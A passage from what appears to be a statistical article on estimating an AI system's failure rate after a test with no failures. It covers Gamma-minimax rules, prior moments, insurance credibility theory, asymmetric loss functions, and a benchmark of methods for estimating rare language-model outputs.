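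The Gamma-minimax rule does limit the worst-case Bayes risk. Over the priors with a mean of 1%, the largest Bayes risk of (x + 1)/200 was 0.002475, which is 30 times the Gamma-minimax value. But the observed share does nearly as well, with a largest Bayes risk over the same priors of μ(1 − μ)/n, or 0.000099, which the Gamma-minimax rule reduces by only 17%. The observed share is zero when no failures are observed, so a criterion under which it performs this well will not produce a cautious estimate in that case.

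A larger Γ protects the evaluator against more priors, but it can also lower the estimated failure rate. In the earlier game with one trial and two possible failure rates, 0 and 19%, a cap of 1% on the prior mean led to an estimate of 0.82% after a pass. If the opponent may use any rates between 0 and 1, the rule for one trial is (x + μ)/2, and the estimate falls to 0.50%.

The ratio of the estimate to the upper bound also changes with the number of trials. After n trials with no failures, the estimate is μ/(1 + √n), which falls roughly as 1/√n, while the bound falls as 3/n. With a prior mean μ of 1%, the estimate is about one-thirtieth of the bound after 100 trials and one-third of it after 10,000, and it exceeds the bound after about 90,000.

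How often the rule underestimates depends on the true rate. The next table applies (x + 0.1)/110 to systems with five different failure rates.

| True rate | Average estimate | Chance that the estimate is too low | Chance that it is less than half the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 90.5% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 0.55% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| 1% | 1.00% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| 2% | 1.91% | 67.7% | 13.3% |
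| 5% | 4.64% | 61.6% | 11.8% |

At a true rate of 2%, the rule underestimates about 68% of the time. Some of these errors are harmless. The evaluator sees two failures 27% of the time and estimates 1.91%, and sees one failure another 27% of the time and estimates 1.00%. The serious error occurs when the evaluator sees no failures, which happens 13% of the time and leads to a reported rate 22 times too low. The ordinary minimax rule never underestimates a 2% rate, because its lowest possible estimate is 4.5%.

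Averaging over all possible results hides the underestimate that follows a test with no failures. In the table, the average estimate is close to the true rate from 0.5% upwards because the estimates after several failures offset those after none. But an evaluator who has just seen no failures has only the one estimate, which is too low for every system with a failure rate above 0.09%.

### Why the estimate is so low

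Squared-error loss is part of the cause, because it depends on the absolute size of an error, not its size relative to the true rate. Reporting 0.09% when the truth is 1% is an error of 0.91 percentage points, which gives a loss of 0.000083. Reporting 5% when the truth is 5.91% gives the same loss, although the first estimate is too low by a factor of 11 and the second by less than a fifth. When the true rate is 1%, even an estimate of zero gives a loss of only 0.0001.

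Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, faced this problem when they compared methods for estimating how often a language model produces a particular output, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They wanted a loss that treats the same relative error alike at every level of rarity and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. Squared error does neither, and it penalises an overestimate more than an underestimate by the same factor. If the true rate is q, reporting 10q gives a loss of 81q², which is 100 times the loss of 0.81q² from reporting q/10.

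This asymmetry also appears in the running example. When the true rate is 2%, the Gamma-minimax rule overestimates in only 32% of tests, but those tests account for slightly more than half of its risk. An evaluator trying to reduce the risk at that rate would have as much reason to worry about the overestimates after three or more failures as about the tests with no failures.

For 100 trials and a mean of 1%, the least favourable prior is Beta(0.1, 9.9). Only 6% of its probability lies on rates above 5%, but those rates contribute about 65% of its mean. Observing no failures removes most of this upper tail, which is why this prior gave the lowest estimate of the three compared earlier.

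The opponent chooses this prior to make the evaluator's squared error large on average over all test results. Large errors are possible mostly for systems that fail often, and these systems nearly always fail several times during the test. The prior is "worst" because of the errors that remain when the evaluator has those failures to work from. It is a lenient prior for judging how bad a system could be after a test with no failures.

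### If the assumed mean is wrong

If the actual prior mean is m, the rule built for μ has a Bayes risk of

[μ² + (1 − 2μ)m]/(1 + √n)²,

whatever the rest of the prior looks like. This exceeds the guaranteed figure by

(1 − 2μ)(m − μ)/(1 + √n)².

With 100 trials and an assumed prior mean of 1%, each percentage point by which the actual mean exceeds 1% adds 0.000081 to the Bayes risk. That is about equal to the Bayes risk guaranteed when the mean is 1%, so an actual mean of 2% roughly doubles the risk.

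Very little of this increase comes from using the wrong rule. An evaluator who knew the actual mean m would still have a Bayes risk of m(1 − m)/(1 + √n)², because higher failure rates are harder to estimate in absolute terms. Using the assumed mean μ instead adds only (m − μ)²/(1 + √n)².

| Actual prior mean | Bayes risk of the rule built for 1% | Bayes risk of the rule built for the actual mean | Estimate after a clean sheet with the actual mean |
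|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000082 | 0.000082 | 0.09% |
| 2% | 0.000163 | 0.000162 | 0.18% |
| 5% | 0.000406 | 0.000393 | 0.45% |
| 10% | 0.000811 | 0.000744 | 0.91% |

If the actual mean is 10% instead of 1%, the evaluator's Bayes risk is only 9% higher than it would have been with the right rule. But after a test with no failures, the evaluator estimates a rate of 0.09%, when the right rule would give 0.91%, ten times as high. This difference adds little to squared error, so a small increase in Bayes risk is no evidence that the assumed mean was safe to use.

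An evaluator who doubts the assumed mean might try to estimate it from the test itself. The usual method, empirical Bayes estimation, is to choose the prior that makes the observed result most probable. Nguyen and colleagues examined this method for a single set of pass/fail trials and found that no Beta prior maximizes that probability. When the test produces zero failures, the probability of that result keeps rising as a approaches zero, and the estimated failure rate falls to zero with it. Fixing the mean at 1% and estimating only s from the data also gives an estimate of zero, because zero failures are then most probable under a prior that divides systems into those that never fail and those that always do. The value of μ therefore has to come from evidence outside the 100 trials.

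## What a known variance or further moments change

Records that support a prior mean usually also show how much failure rates differ between models. Ten earlier models might all have failed about 1% of the time, or nine might never have failed and one might have failed 10% of the time. The average is 1% in both cases, but the standard deviation is close to zero in the first and 3% in the second. An evaluator who knows the standard deviation can restrict Γ to priors that match it, and the estimate after a test with no failures then depends heavily on its value.

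### The rule for a known mean and variance

Suppose Γ contains every prior with mean μ and variance v. Consider the rules (x + sμ)/(n + s), which add s imaginary trials with a failure rate of μ to the real results. Averaging their risk over any prior in Γ gives the Bayes risk

[n(μ(1 − μ) − v) + s²v]/(n + s)².

This depends on the prior only through μ and v, so the opponent cannot change it, and every rule of this form is an equaliser rule. To complete the saddle point, we need the value of s that makes the rule a Bayes rule for some prior in Γ. The rule is the posterior mean under the Beta prior with mean μ and a + b = s, whose variance is μ(1 − μ)/(s + 1). Setting this equal to v gives

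s = μ(1 − μ)/v − 1.

With this s, the rule is Gamma-minimax and the Beta prior is least favourable. The Bayes risk simplifies to v · s/(n + s), so n trials reduce the evaluator's uncertainty to s/(n + s) of its initial value v.

The variance v of a prior with mean μ cannot exceed μ(1 − μ), which it reaches when every system either never fails or always fails. As v approaches this limit, s falls to zero and the rule becomes the observed share x/n. As v approaches zero, s grows without limit and the rule gives μ regardless of the data. In 1970, Jackson, O'Donovan, Zimmer and Deely studied Gamma-minimax rules for priors with two known moments. They did so for the exponential family, a broad class of models that includes pass/fail trials.

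The table gives the results for 100 trials and a prior mean of 1%.

| Prior standard deviation | Imaginary trials, s | Prior probability that θ is below 1 in 1,000 | Estimate after no failures | Estimate after five failures | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 10% | 0.49% | 3.02% | 0.000049 |
| 3% | 10 | 66% | 0.09% | 4.64% | 0.000082 |
| 5% | 2.96 | 85% | 0.03% | 4.88% | 0.000072 |

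A wider prior gives a lower estimate after a test with no failures, even though it may seem more cautious. With the mean fixed at 1%, a larger standard deviation requires some systems with much higher failure rates, balanced by many more that almost never fail. Rates above 5% contribute 4% of the prior mean when the standard deviation is 1%, 65% when it is 3%, and 87% when it is 5%. Observing no failures in 100 trials nearly rules out rates that high, so it removes their contribution to the mean and leaves mostly the large group of systems with rates near zero.

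After five failures the order reverses, because a wider prior gives more weight to the observed rate of 5%. After one failure all three rules give 1%, because the observed rate equals the prior mean. An evaluator who widens the prior to express doubt about a new system therefore gets a higher estimate after several failures and a lower one after none.

### The credibility formula in insurance

Insurers use the same rule to set premiums. They know the average claim rate of a group of policyholders and have a few years of records for each one, and they combine the two as

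Z · (individual average) + (1 − Z) · (group average), with Z = n/(n + N).

Z is called the credibility of the individual record. According to Jewell, in *Credible Means are Exact Bayesian for Exponential Families*, American actuaries proposed the formula in the 1920s on heuristic grounds and found N by experiment. Bailey and Mayerson later showed that it is the exact posterior mean for several pairs of model and prior, including pass/fail data with a Beta prior. Hans Bühlmann then identified the N that makes it the best linear rule for any prior, which is the average variance of a single year's result divided by the variance of the true rates across policyholders. For pass/fail trials, the average variance of a single result is μ(1 − μ) − v, so

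N = [μ(1 − μ) − v]/v = s.

A no-claims discount shows why a larger spread lowers the estimate. If all drivers in a group are about equally careful, a few years without a claim are mostly luck, and the insurer should offer a small discount. If the group mixes very safe drivers with very dangerous ones, the same record is good evidence that a driver is safe, so the discount should be large. The insurer can undercharge some dangerous drivers who have been lucky because it overcharges others and the errors balance across the portfolio, but someone deciding whether to release a single AI system has no portfolio to balance an error.

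Hong and Martin (2021) note in *Imprecise credibility theory* that the formula depends on the prior only through a few averages that have a direct interpretation in the data, but that in most real applications the actuary cannot justify exact values even for these. Bühlmann's result compares only linear rules, whereas the saddle point shows that no rule of any kind has a smaller worst-case Bayes risk over the priors with the given mean and variance. Eichenauer, Lehn and Rettig (1988) explicitly connected credibility theory with gamma-minimax estimation in *A gamma-minimax result in credibility theory*.

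For one prior in Γ, however, a non-linear rule can be far better. Suppose that 90% of systems never fail and 10% fail a tenth of the time, which gives a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 3%. The Bayes rule for this prior estimates a failure rate of almost exactly zero after no failures in testing and 10% after any failures. Its Bayes risk is about 0.00000003, roughly 3,000 times smaller than the Gamma-minimax rule's 0.000082. The evaluator gives up this improvement for a guarantee that holds for every other prior with the same mean and standard deviation.

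### When the variance lies in a range

Few evaluators could defend an exact variance, but some could defend a range. Γ then contains every prior with mean μ and a variance in that range, so the opponent can choose the variance as well as the shape of the prior.

The reciprocal of the Bayes risk shows what the opponent wants:

1/r = 1/v + n/(μ(1 − μ) − v).

The first term measures how precisely the prior alone locates the failure rate, and the second measures how much the n trials add. A larger variance reduces the first term, which helps the opponent. But it also pushes systems towards rates of 0 and 1, where trials give more precise results, and this increases the second term. The sum is smallest when μ(1 − μ) − v = √n · v, so the opponent's preferred variance is

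v₀ = μ(1 − μ)/(1 + √n).

When the variance is v₀, s equals √n, which gives the same rule as when only the mean is known. For 100 trials and a mean of 1%, v₀ is 0.0009, a standard deviation of 3%.

If the variance range contains v₀, the least favourable prior from the mean-only problem is still in Γ. The Bayes rule for that prior has the same Bayes risk at every variance, so the saddle point is the same as without the variance information.

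If the whole range lies below v₀, the evaluator should use the rule for the largest variance in the range. Then s is greater than √n. In the Bayes risk of this rule, v is multiplied by s² − n, which is positive, so the opponent does best by choosing the largest variance allowed. The evaluator's rule already uses that variance, so neither player gains by changing their choice.

If the whole range lies above v₀, then s is less than √n, so the multiplier is negative and the opponent chooses the smallest variance allowed. The evaluator should therefore use that variance.

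In all three cases the rule uses the variance in the range that is closest to v₀.

| What the evaluator knows about the standard deviation | Value the rule uses | Estimate after 100 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 1% | 0.49% |
| Between 1% and 2% | 2% | 0.19% |
| Between 1% and 5% | 3% | 0.09% |
| Between 4% and 6% | 4% | 0.05% |
| At least 5% | 5% | 0.03% |

When a test finds no failures, the mean-only rule estimates a failure rate of 0.09%, and only a cap on the standard deviation below 3% raises that estimate. Such a cap is a strong claim. If the mean is 1% and the standard deviation is at most 1%, the probability that a system fails at least half the time is at most about 1 in 2,400, whereas the mean alone allows 1 in 50. Records of a few dozen earlier models with low failure rates could not establish the stricter limit, because they would probably not include a type of model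 that appears once in 1,000 releases.

Under squared error, it is safer to assume too much spread than too little. Suppose the evaluator assumes a standard deviation of 1% and the true one is 3%. The Bayes risk is then 0.00024, five times what the evaluator would expect under the assumed value and three times what the mean-only rule would give. If the evaluator assumes 5% and the true standard deviation is 1%, the Bayes risk is 0.000093, not quite twice the best achievable. However, assuming more spread also leads to the estimate of 0.03% when a test finds no failures.

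The effect of a given range also depends on the length of the test, because v₀ falls as n rises. A cap of 1% on the standard deviation affects the rule only with fewer than 98², or 9,604, trials, because in a longer test the opponent would choose a smaller standard deviation anyway. A lower limit of 5% affects the rule from nine trials onward.

### Bounds on both moments

The general theorem of Chen and colleagues lets the mean and the average of θ² both vary within bounds. It covers models in which the variance of an observation is quadratic in the unknown parameter, as θ(1 − θ) is for a single pass/fail trial. In such models the risk of a linear rule is also quadratic, so the first two moments of the prior determine its Bayes risk. By the theorem, the game always has a value. When the bounds on both moments affect the solution, some prior in the Pearson family of distributions is least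 favourable, and for pass/fail trials this is a Beta prior.

When two moments are free to vary, the opponent may prefer a mean inside its range. Suppose the prior mean lies between 0.5% and 2%. With no other constraint, the opponent chooses 2%, and the estimate after 100 trials without a failure is 0.18%. If the average of θ² must also be at most 0.0002, the mean can be no higher than 1.41%. At that value every system would have the same failure rate, and the evaluator would know it before testing. The opponent does better with a lower mean, which allows some spread, and the least favourable prior has a mean of 0.90% and a standard deviation of 1.09%. The rule is then approximately (x + 0.67)/174.4, which gives 0.39% after 100 trials without a failure, so ruling out some unfavourable priors more than doubles the estimate.

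In *Gamma-minimax prediction in exponential families with quadratic variance function*, Boratyńska solves the closely related problem of predicting the next observation instead of estimating the underlying rate. The solution covers any closed, bounded and convex set of moment pairs, and Boratyńska proves that exactly one pair in the set is least favourable. For pass/fail trials, the forecaster reports a number d and loses (1 − d)² if the next trial fails and d² if it passes. Under any single prior the best report is the posterior mean, as in estimation, so one might expect the two Gamma-minimax rules to agree.

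When only the mean is known, the Gamma-minimax prediction for the next trial differs from the Gamma-minimax estimate of the failure rate. The expected loss in prediction is the estimation risk plus μ(1 − μ) − v, the average randomness of a single trial. Increasing v lowers this extra term by more than it can raise the estimation risk of the best rule. The opponent therefore chooses zero variance by giving every system a failure rate of exactly μ, and the forecaster does best to report μ regardless of the data. If μ is 1%, the prediction after 100 clean trials is still a 1% chance of failure on the next trial, which is eleven times the estimate of the rate.

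The forecast would still be 1% after 100 failures in 100 trials, so its apparent caution, which the estimation rule lacks, comes from ignoring the data. Ignoring the data also reduces the worst-case expected loss very little. The constant forecast has an expected loss of 0.0099 under every prior with a mean of 1%, while the estimation rule (x + 0.1)/110, used as a forecast, has a worst expected loss of 0.00998. If the prior's standard deviation is 3%, the estimation rule's loss falls to 0.0091 and the constant forecast's loss stays the same. Changing the question from "what is the rate?" to "will the next trial fail?" can therefore change the answer elevenfold under the same prior knowledge and the same squared error.

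### Knowing the first n moments

More moments would narrow Γ further. The k-th moment, the average of θ^k, is the probability that a system drawn from the prior fails k trials in a row. Knowing the first n moments is equivalent to knowing the probability of each number of failures, from 0 to n, in an n-trial test of such a system. Evaluators who test earlier models n times each can learn no more than this about the prior, however many models they test.

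Skibinsky derived the explicit rule for this case and compared its guarantee with the Bayes risk of someone who knows the prior exactly. For n trials and n known moments, the difference is at most 2^(−n), whatever the prior. This bound is of little use for a test with a handful of trials, where the ordinary minimax rule already guarantees about as much. For 100 trials the bound is below 10^(−30), compared with a guarantee of 0.000082 when only a mean of 1% is known.

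A small difference in risk can still be a large multiple when the Bayes risk is tiny. If 90% of systems never fail and 10% fail 60% of the time, 100 trials almost always separate the two groups, and the Bayes risk is about 6 × 10^(−42). Skibinsky's bound would allow the rule based on 100 moments to have a risk billions of times larger. Joshi (1975), in *On the Minimax Estimation of a Random Probability with Known First N Moments*, proved Herbert Robbins's conjecture that the ratio of the Bayes risk to the minimax risk tends to one as n grows, uniformly over all priors. So in a long enough test, knowing more about the prior than its first n moments would barely reduce the evaluator's risk, even in relative terms.

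One more moment removes the difference altogether. After x failures in n trials, the posterior mean is

E[θ^(x+1) · (1 − θ)^(n−x)] / E[θ^x · (1 − θ)^(n−x)],

where E denotes the average over the prior. When multiplied out, the numerator contains powers of θ up to n + 1 and the denominator contains powers up to n. The first n + 1 moments therefore determine every entry in the list of estimates. For a clean sheet the formula has a simple reading. If q(k) is the prior probability of k clean trials in a row, the estimate is 1 − q(n + 1)/q(n), the probability that the next trial ends the run. Data from n-trial tests reveal q(n) but not q(n + 1), which is why n moments fall just short.

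With a single trial, the prior's first two moments determine the estimate. Every prior with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 3% gives an estimate of 0.91% after a pass and 10% after a failure. With 100 trials, the estimates depend on the first 101 moments, and the opponent in the Gamma-minimax game chooses the other 99.

In *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, Robbins lacked the same moment when he tried to estimate the Bayes rule from many earlier cases, each with the same number of trials. He solved this by ignoring one trial of the current case and computing the Bayes estimate for the rest. For a system that passes its first 99 trials, the estimate is one-hundredth of the number of earlier systems with exactly one failure in 100 trials, divided by the number with no failures in their first 99. Suppose that, of 50 earlier systems, four had exactly one failure and 40 passed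 their first 99 trials. The estimate is then (4/40)/100, or 0.1%. It would be zero if no earlier system had failed exactly once, so the method is very sensitive to chance with realistic numbers of systems.

Conversely, *Admissible Estimators of Binomial Probability and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map* (Skibinsky and Rukhin, 1989) gives a formula that recovers the prior's first n + 1 moments from the list of Bayes estimates. It also shows that a list can rise steadily with the number of failures and still not be the Bayes rule for any prior. With three trials, for example, no prior produces the estimates 1/4, 1/3, 2/3 and 3/4. This rule is also inadmissible, which means that some other rule has a risk at least as low at every failure rate and lower at some.

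This result rules out an obvious repair to the mean-only rule. An evaluator who finds 0.09% too low after 100 trials with no failures might raise that estimate to 1% and keep the other 100 estimates. The estimate would then be 1% after either no failures or one, and 1.91% after two. No Bayes rule can give these estimates, because if the posterior mean is the same after no failures and after one, the prior must put all its probability on a single rate (apart from any on θ = 1), and every estimate short of 100 failures would be 1%. The repaired rule is therefore inadmissible under squared error. To justify a higher estimate after no failures, the evaluator has to change either the prior knowledge that defines Γ or the loss.

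## Loss functions that penalise underestimation

After 100 trials without a failure, the squared-error rule for a prior mean of 1% gives an estimate of 0.09%. The estimate is this low partly because squared error penalises a tenfold overestimate a hundred times more than a tenfold underestimate. An evaluator could change the loss and keep the same prior knowledge, but several of the obvious replacements lower the estimate further, and those that raise it depend on a number the evaluator must supply.

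### Dividing squared error by θ(1 − θ)

A common correction to squared error divides it by θ(1 − θ), the variance of a single trial:

L(θ, d) = (d − θ)²/(θ(1 − θ)).

Errors at low failure rates now count for more, but the estimate after a clean sheet falls to zero. To see why, take any rule that reports some d > 0 after a clean sheet. If the true rate is ε, a clean sheet has probability (1 − ε)^n, so the rule's risk is at least

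(1 − ε)^n · (d − ε)²/(ε(1 − ε)).

As ε approaches zero, the numerator approaches d² and the denominator approaches zero, so the risk grows without limit. Knowing the prior mean does not prevent this, because Γ still contains the prior that puts half its probability on ε and half on 2% − ε. That prior has a mean of 1% however small ε is, and the Bayes risk under it is at least half the expression above. Every rule with a finite worst-case risk therefore reports zero when no failures are observed.

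The estimate of 0.09%, for example, has a loss of 0.82 if the true rate is 1 in a million and 83 if it is 1 in 100 million. The observed share x/n has variance θ(1 − θ)/n, so its risk is 1/n at every rate between 0 and 1, or 0.01 for 100 trials. Braess and Dette list it as the minimax rule for this loss. They also show that knowing the rate lies in a given interval hardly lowers the minimax risk in a long test.

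Dividing the loss by a function of the true rate changes how much each system counts, but not the balance between overestimates and underestimates for the same system. To change that balance, the weight must also depend on the estimate.

### A family of losses with adjustable asymmetry

Parulekar and Liu define such a loss by an integral from the true rate to the estimate:

L(θ, d) = ∫ from θ to d of (t − θ) · t^(−α) dt.

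One can picture the estimate moving from θ to d in small steps. Each step costs the distance already covered, multiplied by the weight t^(−α). The weight is largest near zero, so steps towards zero cost more than steps away from it, and a larger α widens the difference. Three values of α give familiar or simple formulas:

- α = 0 gives half the squared error.
- α = 1.5 gives 2(√d − √θ)²/√d.
- α = 2 gives θ/d − ln(θ/d) − 1, the Itakura–Saito loss, which comes from speech processing. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) notes that financial econometricians use a loss of the same type, under the name QLIKE, to judge forecasts of variance.

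At α = 1.5, overestimating a rate by any factor gives the same loss as underestimating it by that factor, and above 1.5 the underestimate gives the larger loss. A tenfold underestimate gives 4.8 times the loss of a tenfold overestimate at α = 2 and 100 times at α = 3. The α = 3 case is the reverse of squared error, where the tenfold overestimate gives 100 times the loss. The asymmetry is weaker for smaller errors. At α = 2, a twofold underestimate gives only 1.6 times the loss of a twofold overestimate.

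Parulekar and Liu propose that evaluators choose α by deciding the smallest error factor that matters and how much more heavily to penalise an underestimate of that size than an equal overestimate. An evaluator who wants to penalise a tenfold underestimate ten times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate needs α of about 2.24. They suggest rough settings of 1.5 for neutral comparisons of methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for product oversight and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk.

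### Why α has no effect under a single prior

With so direct a control over asymmetry, one would expect a larger α to raise the estimate. Under a single prior it changes nothing. The derivative of the loss with respect to d is (d − θ) · d^(−α), and its average over the posterior is

(d − posterior mean) · d^(−α).

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the estimate d is negative below the posterior mean and positive above it, so the posterior mean minimises the expected loss for every α. Possible rates above d contribute negative terms to the derivative, and those below d contribute positive terms. The factor d^(−α) multiplies all of these terms equally, so they still cancel at the posterior mean. For example, an evaluator with the Beta(1, 99) prior reports 0.50% after 100 clean trials whether α is 0, 2 or 6.

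The family belongs to a larger class, the Bregman losses, which measure how far a convex curve rises above its tangent line. *A Dimensionality Reduction Method for Finding Least Favorable Priors* (Dytso, Goldenbaum and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that the posterior mean is the best report under every Bregman loss. According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009), under mild conditions only Bregman losses always make the mean the best report.

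In a Gamma-minimax problem, α can therefore have an effect only by changing which prior is least favourable. Grünwald and Dawid describe in general how the least favourable prior depends on the loss. Each loss defines its own kind of entropy, which is the smallest expected loss achievable against a given distribution, and the opponent chooses the distribution that maximises this entropy.

### An infinite worst case at α = 2

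Under the Itakura–Saito loss, knowing only the prior mean is not enough to define a worst prior. A rule that reports zero after observing no failures has infinite loss whenever the true rate is positive. A rule that reports d > 0 has a loss of about ln(d/ε) − 1 when the true rate is a much smaller ε, and this loss grows without limit as ε shrinks. Letting ε shrink in the earlier prior, half on ε and half on 2% − ε, therefore makes the worst-case Bayes risk infinite for every rule, so the Gamma-minimax criterion cannot choose between them. For α above 2, the loss grows even faster, as a power of 1/ε instead of a logarithm.

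One remedy is to use more prior knowledge. At α = 2, the Bayes risk of the best rule equals the average of ln(posterior mean) minus the average of ln θ. A constraint on the mean does not bound the average of ln θ from below, but an evaluator could add such a bound as a generalised moment constraint. The bound amounts to a claim about the typical order of magnitude of the failure rate, and it excludes any prior under which some systems never fail. Few evaluators could support that claim with records that contain mostly zeros.

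Another remedy is to use a smaller α. If the true rate is zero, a report of d has a loss of d^(2 − α)/(2 − α), which is finite for every α below 2. A report of zero still has an infinite loss whenever the true rate is positive and α is at least 1. Values of α from 1.5 to just below 2 therefore keep the worst case finite, rule out an estimate of zero, and never penalise an underestimate less than an overestimate by the same factor.

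Parulekar and Liu's own remedy is to replace the weight with (t + ε)^(−α), where ε is now a small fixed number. At α = 2 this is the Itakura–Saito loss with ε added to both the true rate and the estimate, so neither sum can reach zero. With this change, the theorem of Dytso and colleagues applies and guarantees that a least favourable prior exists. For 100 trials and a cap on the mean, at least one such prior puts all its probability on at most 202 failure rates.

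### The estimates these losses produce

The exact Gamma-minimax rule for these losses has to be computed numerically, but two priors with a mean of 1% are enough to bound its estimate after no failures from above and below. For α = 1.5, the rule that reports 0.175% after no failures and x/100 otherwise has its largest risk at θ = 0. The risk there is 2√0.00175, or 0.0837, so the rule's Bayes risk is at most 0.0837 under any prior. The Gamma-minimax rule minimises the largest Bayes risk over the allowed priors, so its Bayes risk under any of them is also at most 0.0837.

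- If 99% of systems never fail and 1% always fail, the Bayes risk is at least 0.99 · 2√δ(0). Keeping this below 0.0837 requires δ(0) to be at most 0.18%.
- If every system fails exactly 1% of the time, a clean sheet has probability 0.366, and the Bayes risk is at least 0.366 times the loss from reporting δ(0) when the truth is 1%. This requires δ(0) to be at least 0.13%.

The same steps, with a different comparison rule each time, give the other ranges in the table.

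| Loss | Cost of a tenfold underestimate relative to a tenfold overestimate | Gamma-minimax estimate after 100 clean trials, prior mean 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (α = 0) | 0.01 | 0.09% |
| α = 1.5 | 1 | 0.13% to 0.18% |
| α = 1.75 | 2.2 | 0.077% to 0.089% |
| α = 2, shift of 1 in a million | 4.8 | 0.054% to 0.059% |
| α = 2, shift of 1 in a billion | 4.8 | 0.028% to 0.032% |
| α = 2, no shift | 4.8 | None (every rule has an infinite worst case) |

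Moving from squared error to α = 1.5 raises the estimate by at most a factor of two. Penalising underestimates more heavily than this lowers the estimate, and by α = 1.75 it is below the squared-error estimate.

This happens because these losses also penalise overestimating a rate close to zero more heavily, and that penalty rises faster with α. At α = 1.5, the loss from reporting 0.1% is 0.06 if the system never fails and 0.30 if it fails 1% of the time. At α = 1.9 the losses are 5.0 and 3.6, so the error on the harmless system is now the worse one. A system that never fails is also certain to show no failures in testing, while a system with a 1% failure rate does so only 37% of the time. The opponent can choose a prior that puts nearly all its probability on harmless systems and still satisfies the constraint on the mean.

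The prior mean itself has almost stopped mattering. The comparison rules limit the risk at every failure rate, so nearly the same ranges hold for an evaluator with no prior knowledge at all. Under squared error that evaluator would report 4.5%. Braess and Dette give a figure in between for the entropy loss,

θ · ln(θ/d) + (1 − θ) · ln((1 − θ)/(1 − d)),

which behaves like α = 1 when failures are rare. The rule they cite, which is close to minimax in long tests, gives 0.5/(n + 1.25) after a clean sheet, or 0.49% for 100 trials. So without prior knowledge, each step towards a harsher penalty on underestimates produces a lower estimate.

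The shift is not a satisfactory source of caution either. Its purpose is to keep the arithmetic finite, but reducing it from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion nearly halves the estimate. An evaluator would have to defend the size of the shift as carefully as the prior mean.

### How the penalty changes the ranking of estimators

These losses were designed for a different task, comparing methods on problems where the answer is known. The benchmark in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random inputs. For each combination, Wu and Hilton chose 256 tokens (words or word fragments) that the model produced with a probability between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method had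 to estimate these probabilities with 65,536 runs of the model.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss because it depends only on the ratio between the truth and the estimate. But many of their methods often returned exactly zero, for which the loss is undefined, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula that made the zeros positive. Parulekar and Liu object that fitting the formula requires the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice. Their shifted loss can score a zero directly.

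Parulekar and Liu compared four methods. Two use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the rare output and then corrects for the search. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) records the model's internal activations, splits them into parts, and recombines the parts as if they were independent. Their own method, GA-AMLS, moves through the space of activations in stages, each closer to the rare output than the last. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) over the eight input types, weighted so that a token's rarity does not dominate.

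| Penalty | Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (α = 1.5) | GA-AMLS | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 |
| | QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 |
| | Better importance-sampling method | 225 | 443 | 380 |
| Harsher on underestimates (α = 2) | GA-AMLS | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| | QLD | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| | Better importance-sampling method | 83,800 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

Under the symmetric penalty, GA-AMLS does clearly better than QLD on two models and about as well on the third. Under the harsher penalty, QLD does better on all three, by factors of 5 to 85. QLD tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens, so it avoids the largest penalties. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average but sometimes underestimates by several orders of magnitude, and at α = 2 a few such errors dominate its score.

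Wu and Hilton had ranked both importance-sampling methods above QLD. The treatment of zeros explains at least part of the reversal, though Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the QLD code that had made QLD look worse. The symmetric result is the less reliable of the two, because the true probability of a one-in-a-billion token is estimated from only about four occurrences. When the team removed the tokens with the least reliable true values, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model. All the models are tiny by current standards, and the "failure" is a single word, not a harmful action.

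QLD's success is consistent with the result that α has no effect under a single prior. It shows only that, of two flawed methods, the one that errs upwards incurs less loss. An evaluator whose posterior is correct gains nothing by inflating the posterior mean, at α = 2 or any other value.

### Losses that favour a report above the mean

Gneiting's result implies that an evaluator who wants an estimate above the mean of a single posterior must use a loss function outside the Bregman class. Reliability engineers and economists have developed several such losses.

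The quantile loss is k · (θ − d) when the estimate d is below the failure rate θ, and d − θ when it is above. The estimate that minimises the expected loss is the posterior quantile at k/(k + 1), the value that the failure rate stays below with that probability. The evaluator therefore reports the 95% quantile if an underestimate is penalised 19 times as heavily as an equal overestimate, and the median if the two are penalised equally.

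The linear-exponential loss is

L(θ, d) = exp(c(θ − d)) − c(θ − d) − 1, with c > 0.

For large errors, the loss grows exponentially when the estimate is too low and roughly linearly when it is too high. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the best estimate, (1/c) · ln E[exp(cθ)], where E is the average over the posterior.

Norstrøm (1996), in *The Use of Precautionary Loss Functions in Risk Analysis*, designed a loss specifically for low failure rates with serious consequences. Norstrøm argued that no such analysis should be able to return a failure probability of zero, and so divided squared error by the estimate, (d − θ)²/d, which becomes infinite as d approaches zero. The best report is the square root of the posterior average of θ², or equivalently

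√(posterior mean² + posterior variance).

In Norstrøm's example of an offshore pump, this raised the estimate by 33%, from 51.7 to 68.7 failures per million hours. The increase is larger when less is known, because the variance is then larger relative to the squared mean. Dividing by d² instead of d penalises underestimation more strongly, and the best estimate is then the mean of θ² divided by the mean of θ.

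The next table applies these formulas to the running example. It uses the Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior, which is least favourable for squared error, and its posterior after 100 clean trials. A different loss would have a different least favourable prior, so the figures only approximate the Gamma-minimax estimates.

| Loss | Setting | Best report after 100 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Power-weighted | Any α | 0.09% |
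| Quantile | Under- and overestimates cost the same | 0.0005% |
| Quantile | Underestimates cost 9 times as much | 0.24% |
| Quantile | Underestimates cost 19 times as much | 0.53% |
| Quantile | Underestimates cost 99 times as much | 1.4% |
| Linear-exponential | c = 50 | 0.12% |
| Linear-exponential | c = 100 | 0.21% |
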